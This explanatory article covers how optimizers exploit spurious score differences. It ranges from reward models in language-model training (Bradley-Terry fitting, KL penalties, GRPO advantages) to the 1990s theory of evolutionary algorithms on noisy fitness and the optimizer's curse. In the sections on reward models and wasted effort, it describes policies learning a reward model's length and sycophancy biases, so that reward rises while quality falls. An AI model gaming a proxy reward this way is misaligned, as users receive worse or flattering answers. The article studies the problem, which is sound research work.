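# How optimizers exploit spurious fine distinctions in learned objectives

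## What a spurious fine distinction is

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the candidate with the highest score. A spurious fine distinction is a difference in score between two candidates that are actually equally good. The optimizer acts on spurious and real differences alike because the score doesn't distinguish them. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection, have worked on this difficulty since the late 1980s. It has since arisen again in the training of language models, where the score often comes from a neural network that imitates human judgments of quality.

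Skywork V1, a publicly available reward model, provides an example of a spurious fine distinction. The request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several right answers because the tournament has several events. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles, for instance, and Simona Halep won the women's. Someone who asks for "a winner" has no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet Skywork V1 gives six correct answers very different scores, and it scores one of them below a wrong answer.

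The score differences among the six correct answers are spurious distinctions. Scoring one of them below a wrong answer is an outright mistake, but it has the same cause. Once the scoring errors that separate equally good answers grow as large as the usual gap between right and wrong answers, some right answers will score below some wrong ones. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor one kind of correct answer for no good reason, and occasionally a false one.

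### Evolutionary algorithms and selection pressure

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as a few dozen designs for an aircraft wing. It makes new candidates by randomly changing existing ones and often by mixing the features of two parents. It then scores the results, keeps the better ones and repeats the process with them. A candidate's score is called its fitness, but the word has two meanings. True fitness is the quality the engineer wants. Measured fitness is the number that a simulation or test run returns, including any error, and the algorithm selects candidates using only that number.

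Selection pressure is how strongly an algorithm favours high scores over low ones. The usual measure is selection intensity, which is the mean score of the chosen candidates minus the mean score of all candidates, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top half of a large population gives an intensity of about 0.8, and keeping the top 1% gives about 2.7.

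Many selection rules use only the order of the scores, so a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points. If all the wing designs fly equally well and their scores differ only because of measurement error, an algorithm that keeps the higher-scoring half still applies the same selection intensity, about 0.8, but it selects only for error.

### Why a reward model almost never calls a tie

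Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn one from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores.

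The step from preferences to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. To fit the model, developers run both responses of each pair through the network and adjust its weights to lower the loss, which is $-\log P(\text{preferred beats rejected})$ averaged over all pairs. The loss depends only on gaps, so adding five points to every score would not change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines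 them, that only the gap matters, and that each judgment is independent of the others and of who made it. The book adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

The formula has no outcome for "equally good". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the stronger of two items always gets the higher probability of winning, unless their strengths are exactly equal. A neural network's score has many digits, so two different texts will rarely get the same score except through rounding.

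The formula can express indifference. A score gap of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 50.25 percent, so the pair is effectively a toss-up. The problem starts when an optimizer uses the scores without converting them to probabilities.

The training data also do little to keep the scores of equally good responses equal. Suppose an annotator has to choose between two equally good answers and picks the first. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the score gap in favour of the first answer grows, so the network learns a distinction from an effectively random choice. If many annotators judged the same pair and split evenly, their votes would pull the gap back to zero, but a single vote has no opposing votes to offset it.

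Developers often avoid arbitrary labels by discarding close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses when they used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This practice also removes the examples from which a network could have learned that two answers are equal.

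In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two different translations with the closest scores to make a tied pair. In a tied pair, the translation with the slightly higher score still counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the model's translations worse. This no longer happened when the researchers labelled the ties as ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with older variants that include a probability of a tie. One of these variants, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, assumes that a judge perceives no difference below a certain threshold.

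Statistical models of ties are more than half a century old, but preference data that include ties are scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also extends the Bradley-Terry model in this way, had no human-labelled preference data with ties to use, because such data are expensive and slow to collect.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This amounts to a single round of an evolutionary algorithm. If ten responses are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even though that response is no better than the other nine.

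Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that responses like the high-scoring ones come up more often. Without some restraint this pushes the policy toward whatever text the reward model scores highest, which may resemble nothing that the annotators ever judged. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drift. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and training maximizes

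$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL(policy, starting model)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reward model's training distribution. A reward model is more trustworthy on text that resembles its training data.

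The KL penalty weakens the effect of spurious and real reward gaps by the same rule. In the optimal policy for this objective, which Chen and colleagues write out, the odds of response A against response B are the odds under the starting model multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the starting model writes two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the optimal policy writes the favoured answer 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.05. Real training runs move towards this limit but stop well short of it.

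*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning, and it has become a common way to do this training. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network to estimate the policy's expected score on a given prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the loop in its standard form. The training program draws a batch of prompts, samples a group of responses to each from the current policy, and scores every response with the reward model. It turns the scores into advantages, the numbers that determine how much more or less likely each response should become. It then updates the policy in several small steps, with a limit that discourages large jumps in probability,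 and starts over with the updated policy. (That version does without a KL penalty; others include one.) The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Suppose four correct answers to one prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update will make two correct answers less likely. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so unless the scores are all equal, at least one correct answer will be made less likely. If they are exactly equal, every deviation is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy, which is the right result for four answers of equal merit. Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem, because it enlarges small gaps when a group's scores are close together, as *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li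 and colleagues, 2025) argues for image generators.

### Fresh noise and fixed error

The harm a spurious distinction does depends a good deal on the kind of error behind it. One kind is fresh noise, which is error that arises anew at each measurement. For example, a coach who times a runner with a hand-held stopwatch presses the button a little early or late, by a different amount each time, so over ten runs at the same speed the errors largely cancel.

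An examiner who favours neat handwriting makes a different kind of error. The examiner gives a neat essay a few marks too many, and will do so again on a second reading. This is fixed error, which stays the same every time the same candidate is scored. Pupils can also find out about it and practise their handwriting, whereas runners can't train to benefit from errors made by a coach's thumb on the stopwatch.

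Jin and Branke's survey *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (2005) makes this distinction for evolutionary algorithms. It describes a noisy fitness function as one that returns the true value plus a random error that averages zero. One of its examples is the evolution of neural network designs, where the same design can get a different fitness each time because its training starts from random weights. Averaging $n$ measurements divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred measurements reduce it to a tenth.

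An approximated fitness function is a model that engineers fit to data and use in place of an evaluation that takes a lot of computation. Once built, the model has a deterministic and systematic error, so repeating an evaluation returns the same wrong number. Jin and Branke propose using the true fitness function for at least some evaluations.

A reward model in ordinary use is an approximated fitness function. If it scores the correct Wimbledon answer below a wrong one, it will do so every time. Going back to the true fitness function would mean asking people again, and avoiding that work is much of the reason for having a reward model.

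Fixed errors differ in how far an optimizer can exploit them. An error that adds the same amount to every response has no effect, because it doesn't change the rankings and GRPO subtracts it out. An error specific to one text can determine which response best-of-N selects, but a policy can learn little from it that applies to other prompts. Errors that follow a recognizable feature of the text are more dangerous, because a policy can learn the feature and apply it everywhere. Such errors are also common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also found biases related to the style of particular language models and the order in which answers appear.

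### Wasted effort or a wrong direction

Selection on meaningless differences can mislead an optimizer, but sometimes it only wastes effort. If the noise is redrawn at each evaluation, selection among equally good candidates is random. The algorithm wastes evaluations and the population drifts, but not in any one direction for long. Even a fixed error can be fairly harmless. A policy that always names Djokovic and never Halep, when either answer is correct, loses some variety but still gives the user a right answer.

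Two answers may be equally good even if one is a little longer. A reward model that scores the longer one higher has drawn a spurious distinction. If the policy learns from it, its answers will get longer and longer. The score keeps rising even after the extra length starts to do harm, and the optimizer then chooses worse answers over better ones. Reward hacking is this combination of rising reward and stagnant or falling quality. Lambert traces the risk to the reward being "at best a proxy objective".

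Evolutionary computation has three main remedies for measurement error: measuring a candidate again, requiring a minimum lead before accepting a new candidate, and averaging over many similar candidates so that their errors cancel. Researchers devised them mostly for noise that varies with each measurement. Measuring again works only if the error changes between measurements, and averaging works only if the candidates' errors differ. A reward model that favours long answers repeats its error each time it scores the same answer, so measuring again does not help. If all the candidates are long, they share that error, so averaging does not help either.

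## How selection acts on noisy scores: the theory of the 1990s

Selecting on noisy scores still improves a population, but the real gain is smaller than the measured gain, and the shortfall grows as the candidates become more alike. Miller and Goldberg calculated the size of this shortfall for tournament selection in their 1995 paper *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until it has filled the next generation.

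Larger tournaments select more strongly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a tournament's selection intensity $I$ is the average number of standard deviations by which the winner's score exceeds the population mean. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.42 for eight and 1.54 for ten. The same figures apply to best-of-N selection.

### How much of a lead is real

Suppose first that the scores contain no error, and let $\sigma_F$ be the standard deviation of true fitness in the population. By the definition of selection intensity, the chosen candidates are on average $I$ standard deviations above the mean. If their offspring are on average as good as they are, mean fitness rises by $I\sigma_F$ in one generation.

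Adding fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_N$ to every score gives the measured scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_N^2}$, because the variances of independent errors add. The chosen candidates' measured lead over the average is $I$ times that, so the noise makes their lead look bigger.

Part of that lead is luck. A candidate with an unusually high score is probably better than average, but it has probably also had a favourable error, and a second measurement would on average come out lower. This is regression to the mean. When both quality and noise follow bell curves, the real share of any lead is the share of the variance that comes from true fitness, $\sigma_F^2/(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_N^2)$. Multiplying the apparent lead by this share gives the rise in true fitness, in the form that Jin (2004), in *Evolutionary Computation in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*,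 attributes to Miller and Goldberg:

$$\text{rise in mean true fitness} = I\,\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_N^2}}$$

Suppose an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of eight candidates, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1. If true fitness also has a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 2.01 points above average, but its true fitness is only 1.01 points above average. If true fitness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner still scores 1.43 points above average, but its true fitness is only 0.014 points above average.

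| Spread of true fitness | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | True lead without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, all eight candidates are equally good, so the whole apparent lead is a spurious distinction. That lead is almost the same as in the two rows above, so someone who saw only the winning scores could hardly distinguish the three cases.

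A population moves down this table as it evolves. Selection discards the worse candidates, so the survivors become more alike and $\sigma_F$ shrinks, while the noise stays the same. Without noise, halving the spread of true fitness halves the next generation's progress. Once noise dominates, the formula reduces to roughly $I\sigma_F^2/\sigma_N$, and halving the spread cuts progress to a quarter.

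Miller and Goldberg checked their predictions on onemax, a test problem in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones and its true fitness is the number of ones. For example, with strings of 100 digits, tournaments of two and noise with a standard deviation of 5, the effect of noise grows as the population improves. In a random starting population, half the digits are ones and true fitness also has a standard deviation of 5. Noise then cuts the gain per generation by less than a third, from 2.8 ones to 2.0. When 99 percent of the digits are ones, the standard deviation of true fitness has fallen to about 1, and the same noise cuts the gain by four fifths, from 0.56 to 0.11.

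### Small populations and unequal noise

The onemax figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the digits in different positions vary independently across the population. In *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, Rattray and Shapiro object that selection makes the members of a finite population more alike than this assumption allows, and that Miller and Goldberg's model of selection in effect assumes an infinite population.

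Their own analysis uses Boltzmann selection, which gives each candidate a chance of reproducing proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $F$ is its measured fitness and $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. In an infinite population, normally distributed noise then has no effect on progress. This is consistent with the formula above, because the intensity of Boltzmann selection grows with the spread of the measured scores by just enough to offset the noise, whereas a tournament's selection intensity is fixed.

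Finite populations lose this compensation. Noise makes the reproduction chances more unequal, so a few lucky candidates supply a larger part of the next generation. When selection is weak, each round removes about a fraction $e^{(\beta\sigma_N)^2}/P$ of the variance in true fitness from a population of $P$ candidates, compared with $1/P$ without noise. If $\beta\sigma_N$ is 1, the population loses this variance about 2.7 times as fast. Noise therefore slows progress both directly and by reducing the variation that later progress depends on.

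Miller and Goldberg's model also assumes that all candidates have equally noisy scores. If some are noisier than others, strong selection can favour the noisy ones. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) demonstrated this with a dice game in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. The player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the points, but a four ends the game and wipes out the score. Each candidate is a rule for stopping once the total reaches a target. Another roll adds 17/6 points on average but carries a one-in-six chance of losing the current total, so stopping at about 17 gives the best average score.

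Goschin and colleagues ran populations of 100 candidates for 1,000 generations, with only the targets 10, 16 and 22 available. Selection in proportion to score strongly favoured 16. Keeping the top half of the population consistently produced 10, the cautious rule, and keeping the top tenth consistently produced 22, the risky one. They proved that, in infinite populations, keeping the top tenth favours the candidate with the highest 90th percentile, whatever its average. A candidate that usually scores nothing but occasionally scores high can therefore beat one that scores steadily. Strict selection moves the population towards risky candidates, which is the wrong direction if the aim is a high average, even though every score in this game is unbiased and the noise is fresh at every roll.

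### Why progress stops before the optimum

Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms for problems whose candidates are lists of ordinary numbers, such as the dimensions of a wing. They create new candidates by adding small random steps to the parents. *Evolutionary algorithms in noisy environments* (Beyer, 2000) reports that noise has two main effects on both evolution strategies and genetic algorithms: it slows their convergence and leaves them some distance from the optimum.

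The standard test problem is the sphere, which has $d$ parameters and a loss equal to their squared distance from the optimum. It represents many other problems because most smooth functions are roughly quadratic near an optimum. The strategy here creates a set of offspring around a central point and averages the best $\mu$ of them to get the next central point.

The stalling distance follows from the Miller-Goldberg formula. Suppose the central point is a distance $R$ from the optimum, and each offspring takes a random step with standard deviation $s$ in each of the $d$ directions.

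- A step directly towards the optimum improves fitness by about $2R$ times its length. The offspring's true fitness therefore has a spread of $2Rs$, and that is the $\sigma_F$ on which selection can work.
- Sideways steps lead away from the optimum. They cost each offspring about $ds^2$, but averaging $\mu$ offspring cancels most of them and reduces the cost to $ds^2/\mu$.

Without noise the gain from selection is $2IRs$. It shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the sideways cost shrinks with the square of the step size. A strategy that takes small enough steps can thus always make progress. With noise and small steps, the gain is about $I(2Rs)^2/\sigma_N$, which also shrinks with the square of the step size. Smaller steps no longer help. Setting the gain equal to the cost, $s$ drops out and leaves the residual distance:

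$$R_\infty = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\sigma_N}{4\mu I}}$$

Beyer and Arnold give this formula in *The Steady State Behavior of (µ/µI, λ)-ES on Ellipsoidal Fitness Models* as an approximation for strategies whose steps have become small. They call $I$ the progress coefficient. With ten dimensions and the best 5 of 35 offspring selected as parents, $I$ is about 1.52, so the strategy stalls about 0.57 from the optimum when the noise has standard deviation 1. The distance is proportional to the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise to a hundredth brings the strategy only ten times closer, to 0.057. Using more parents also reduces the distance.

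Beyer and Arnold extended the result to stretched and tilted bowls, where the expected shortfall in true fitness is $d\sigma_N/(4\mu I)$ however stretched the bowl is. They derived this by assuming that every independent direction contributes equally to the shortfall, which they argued for but did not prove. They then simulated three differently shaped bowls in 30 and 100 dimensions, with 60 offspring and between 1 and 59 parents, and averaged the shortfall over 200,000 generations for each setting. The results agreed well with the formula, except that some runs diverged when almost every offspring became a parent, leaving hardly any selection.

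In *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, Kruisselbrink (2012) tested two algorithms on the ten-dimensional sphere. One was an evolution strategy with 5 parents and 35 offspring that evolves its own step sizes. The other was CMA-ES, which also learns in which directions to take larger steps. He did 100 runs of 10,000 evaluations at each noise level (0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) and recorded the median distance to the optimum throughout the search.

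For the first few hundred evaluations, both algorithms approached the optimum equally fast at every noise level, because the candidates still differed by far more than the errors in their scores. A test that short would have revealed no problem. Then each noisy search slowed and stopped making progress. Noisier scores made it stop earlier and farther from the optimum. Near the end, selection picked parents almost at random. The step sizes also stopped shrinking, and in single runs they fluctuated within limits.

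Fresh noise therefore limits how precisely an evolution strategy can locate an optimum, but it doesn't push the search past the optimum or off to one side.

### Parents with undeserved scores

The strategies above discard all parents after one generation. Others keep a parent until an offspring beats it, which prevents good solutions from being lost by chance but, when scores are noisy, also preserves solutions that scored well by luck. If the algorithm scores each parent only once, a parent with a favourable error is hard to replace, while an offspring with an unfavourable error tends to be rejected. Over time, the surviving parent's recorded score comes to exceed its true fitness.

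Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, call the difference between the parent's recorded score and its true score overvaluation. They analysed the simplest case, with one parent and one offspring per generation. If mutations have no effect, every candidate is equally good and the parent's error is the largest error so far. For normally distributed noise, this averages about 1.5 standard deviations after 10 candidates, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000, so the recorded best score keeps rising although nothing has improved. When mutations do have an effect, occasional real improvements replace the overvalued parent, and the overvaluation settles at a stable average.

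*An Empirical Comparison of Selection Methods in Evolutionary Algorithms* found in simulations that, as expected, algorithms that replace the whole population are "remarkably immune to evaluation noise", while those that retain parents are much less so. Arnold and Beyer found that the obvious remedy, re-measuring the parent in every generation, did not speed up progress on the sphere at the best step size. The algorithm that never re-measured its parent made at least as much progress per generation, and clearly more when the noise was strong, with half as many evaluations.

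Arnold and Beyer explain that an inflated parental score raises the score an offspring must beat. Most small apparent improvements in a noisy setting are errors, and an overvalued parent causes the algorithm to reject them, along with some real improvements. For finite step sizes, they calculated that the required score ends up higher than it should be. They suggest that remeasuring the parent occasionally may work better than doing so always or never. Overvaluing the parent is an unintended form of threshold selection, in which the algorithm deliberately requires offspring to beat the parent by a set margin.

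Overvaluation can still ruin a search by making its steps too small. A common rule enlarges the steps when more than a fifth of offspring beat their parent and shrinks them when fewer do. Hardly any offspring beat an overvalued parent, so the rule shrinks the steps, which makes success even rarer. In one of Arnold and Beyer's runs in 40 dimensions, the search made a real improvement only twice after its 500th generation.

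More recent theory has strengthened the case for not re-measuring the parent's score. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) studied LeadingOnes, a problem in which the score of a string of $n$ digits is the number of ones before the first zero. In their simplest noise model, each evaluation misreads one random digit with probability $q$. They proved that an algorithm that changes one digit at a time and never re-measures its parent takes at most about $n^2(1+q)/(1-q)^2$ steps on average to find the optimum. If half of all evaluations contain an error, this bound is $6n^2$ steps, compared with $n^2$ without noise. Earlier work had shown that, with re-measurement, the time stays manageable only if the error rate falls about as fast as $(\log n)/n^2$ as $n$ grows.

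Re-measurement does so badly here because one misread digit near the start of a long run of ones gives an excellent parent a very low score, and a much worse offspring can then replace it. Without re-measurement, a bad reading of a good parent doesn't cause this damage. If a lucky reading gives a parent too high a score, the algorithm can still recover by finding an offspring whose true score is that high. In this model that usually takes changing a single digit, so recovery doesn't take too long. Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other standard problems, but their proof covers only this problem, where errors are small and easy to repair.

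Neither choice helps against a reward model's fixed errors, and an offspring may also inherit the feature that inflated its parent's score.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same effect in one-time choices. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. An analyst estimates the value of several options, such as ways of developing an oil field, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

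*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the short proof. The chosen option's true value can't exceed that of the truly best option, and its estimate can't be lower than the best option's estimate. The chosen option's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, whatever the errors are. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed or independent.

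When the options are equally valuable and the errors are normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. These values are the same as the tournament intensities because, when the options are equal, the top estimate's entire lead is due to error.

Real differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. That paper considered three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a simulation error.

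| Gap between neighbouring options | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the uncorrected figures. With a gap of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92 percent of the time but overestimates it by a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

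A sound decision can still lead to disappointment. Disappointment is greatest in the first row, where all three options are equally good and no choice could have been a mistake. An error that the options share doesn't help one beat another. If the analyst overestimates the amount of oil in the field, for example, every development plan looks too good. Smith and Winkler therefore expected positively correlated errors to reduce the disappointment that comes from choosing the maximum.

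Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth and moves each new estimate part of the way back towards it. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the analyst keeps a fraction $\sigma_F^2/(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_N^2)$ of each estimate's distance from the prior, the same fraction as in the Miller-Goldberg formula. If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, this corrects the expectations without changing the ranking, so the analyst makes the same choice but is less disappointed on average.

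Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the values of the options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The first estimate shrinks to 0.4 and the second to 0.96, so the second option is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that an analyst often has no good source for these probability distributions. The problem is worse for a reward model, since its errors on a new kind of text may be much larger than on the text used to measure them.

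### When noise helps

Some randomness in selection is useful. A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than everything close to it but worse than something farther away. To leave, the search has to pass through worse candidates, which an algorithm that always picks the truly better candidate will never do. Many selection rules therefore include deliberate randomness. Kruisselbrink points out that noise in the scores has a similar effect, and cites theoretical studies in which adding a little noise made a search more reliable or faster.

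Noise is also most likely to reverse comparisons between candidates of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters least. If two candidates differ by three times the standard deviation of the noise, a single comparison of their noisy scores picks the better one 98 percent of the time. This falls to 76 percent if they differ by one standard deviation, and to 53 percent if they differ by a tenth of one. Noise can also produce a lucky score that lets a search leave a poor solution, but a fixed error can't, because it is the same every time a candidate is scored.

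*Selection in the Presence of Noise* (2003) proposes counting the noise as part of the randomness an algorithm needs. In a stochastic tournament, for instance, the higher-scoring candidate wins only with a set probability. If noise already lets the worse candidate win sometimes, the designer can raise that probability instead of using extra evaluations to reduce the noise. This works while the candidates still differ clearly. If the designer wants the better candidate to win 80 percent of the time, but the gap between the candidates' true scores has shrunk to a tenth of the noise, even always picking the higher score achieves only 53 percent.

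## Measuring again or enlarging the population, 1988 to 2026

Two of the remedies for fresh noise use extra evaluations, so using more for one leaves fewer for the other. Resampling, or explicit averaging, scores each candidate $m$ times, which cuts the error from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ but takes $m$ times as many evaluations. Population averaging, or implicit averaging, scores more candidates once each and relies on the errors of similar candidates to cancel.

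Suppose half of 100 wing designs have long tips and half have short ones, and the two groups don't otherwise differ on average. A single score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, but the difference between the groups' average scores has an error of only $0.2\sigma$. Selection therefore tends to keep the better kind of tip, although it often chooses wrongly between two individual designs.

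A bigger population doesn't make any individual score more accurate. Morinaga and Akimoto (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, express this limit as a rank correlation, which is 1 when the measured order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. If a comparison between two candidates is right with probability $p$, the correlation approaches $2p-1$ as the population grows, or about 0.52 when $p$ is 0.76. Resampling can bring it as close to 1 as the number of available evaluations allows.

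When an optimizer needs a single winner, whether it should score more candidates or score each one more often depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose it has a budget of 100 evaluations and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If true fitness also has a standard deviation of 1, the choice hardly matters. By the Miller-Goldberg formula, the winner's expected true fitness is 1.77 above the candidates' average when the optimizer scores 100 candidates once, and 1.84 above it when it scores 50 candidates twice. If true fitness has a standard deviation of only 0.1, scoring five candidates 20 times each gives a lead of 0.047, nearly twice the 0.025 from scoring 100 candidates once.

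### The dispute over a fixed budget

In 1988, Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette concluded that, for the genetic algorithm they studied, a larger population was a better use of evaluations than more measurements per candidate. Beyer later reached the opposite conclusion for evolution strategies with a single parent, finding that on the sphere function they should measure their offspring more often instead of creating more of them. Jin and Branke report that experiments on the sphere and on Rastrigin's function, a bowl covered in small dips, confirmed this, and that adding parents also did worse than adding measurements. Arnold and Beyer then analysed strategies that average their selected parents and found that, on the sphere, adding parents worked better than adding measurements, provided the ratio of parents to offspring was suitable.

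The last two answers differ because the strategies use their selected candidates differently. By the previous section's formula for the sphere, a strategy stalls with an expected shortfall of $d\sigma_N/(4\mu I)$, where $\mu$ is the number of parents it averages. With a single parent, extra offspring can only raise the selection intensity $I$, which grows slowly, from 1.54 with ten offspring to 2.51 with a hundred. Measuring each of ten offspring ten times helps more, because it divides the noise by 3.2. If the strategy averages several parents, the shortfall is inversely proportional to their number, so it falls faster than it would with resampling.

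For 100 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 evaluations per generation, the formula gives these shortfalls:

| Offspring | Measurements of each | Parents averaged | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 0.8 |

This formula does not cover the 1988 genetic algorithm. But genetic algorithms mix the features of their parents, so it is not surprising that their result resembles the one for averaged parents.

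The advantage of large populations also depends on the problem. Halim, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, cite experiments published by Ahrari and colleagues in 2023, in which the algorithm used 1,024 evaluations per generation. The settings ranged from scoring 1,024 candidates once each to scoring four candidates 256 times each. Population averaging did better only when the function was steep and symmetric about its optimum and the noise was equally strong everywhere. Symmetry plausibly matters because the average of parents scattered around an optimum lies close to it only if they are scattered evenly.

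Rakshit, Konar and Das (2016), in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, point to evidence that resampling heavily with a small population can lose good solutions because the algorithm explores too little. Jin and Branke describe a compromise in which the algorithm estimates a candidate's fitness from the scores of its neighbours. This saves evaluations, but it assumes that fitness changes smoothly and that the noise is similar throughout the neighbourhood.

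### Measuring some candidates more than others

Candidates that are close in quality take far more measurements to rank. To put two candidates in the right order 95 percent of the time, an algorithm has to measure each about $5.4(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ times, where $\Delta$ is the true gap between them and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. That is six measurements when the gap equals the noise and 541 when it is a tenth of the noise. If the candidates are equally good, no number is enough, so adaptive schemes need a limit to keep them from using the whole budget on a choice that doesn't matter.

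According to Jin and Branke, Aizawa and Wah were probably the first to propose adapting the number of measurements during a run. One of Aizawa and Wah's schemes raised the number from generation to generation, which makes sense because candidates become more similar as the population converges. Another gave more measurements to candidates whose scores varied more. The survey by Rakshit, Konar and Das distinguishes schemes that fix a candidate's share of the measurements once from sequential schemes, which take a few measurements and continue only if those aren't enough.

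A selection race measures a whole population in rounds. The algorithm first scores every candidate a few times and estimates a range that probably contains each one's true fitness. It drops candidates whose range lies wholly below those of the leaders and accepts candidates whose range lies clearly above the rest. It then measures only the undecided ones again, and repeats these steps until it has enough winners or runs out of evaluations.

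In 2009, Hansen and colleagues proposed a more direct test of whether noise matters. The algorithm scores some candidates again and checks how much their ranks change. Errors of any size affect a rank-based algorithm only if they change the candidates' order. The test can't distinguish poor measurements from equally good candidates, however, because the ranks change in both cases.

Halim and colleagues describe several later variants of CMA-ES that respond to noise in different ways:

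- OPL-CMA-ES scores candidates again, measures the changes in rank and enlarges the population if they are large.
- LRA-CMA-ES keeps the population fixed and learns less from each generation when the direction of improvement is unclear.
- RA-CMA-ES splits the measurements into two halves and computes a direction from each. If the two directions disagree, it measures every candidate more often.

Their own method, confidence-based ranking, concentrates the measurements on candidates that might be selected. It scores each candidate three times, then compares every pair with Welch's t-test, which checks for a difference between two averages and allows for unequal noise. It ranks the candidates by how many others they clearly beat. Candidates that the test can't separate from the top group get more measurements, up to a limit that rises with the spread of their scores. If many candidates are still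 tied at the end of a generation, the method raises the limit for the next generation.

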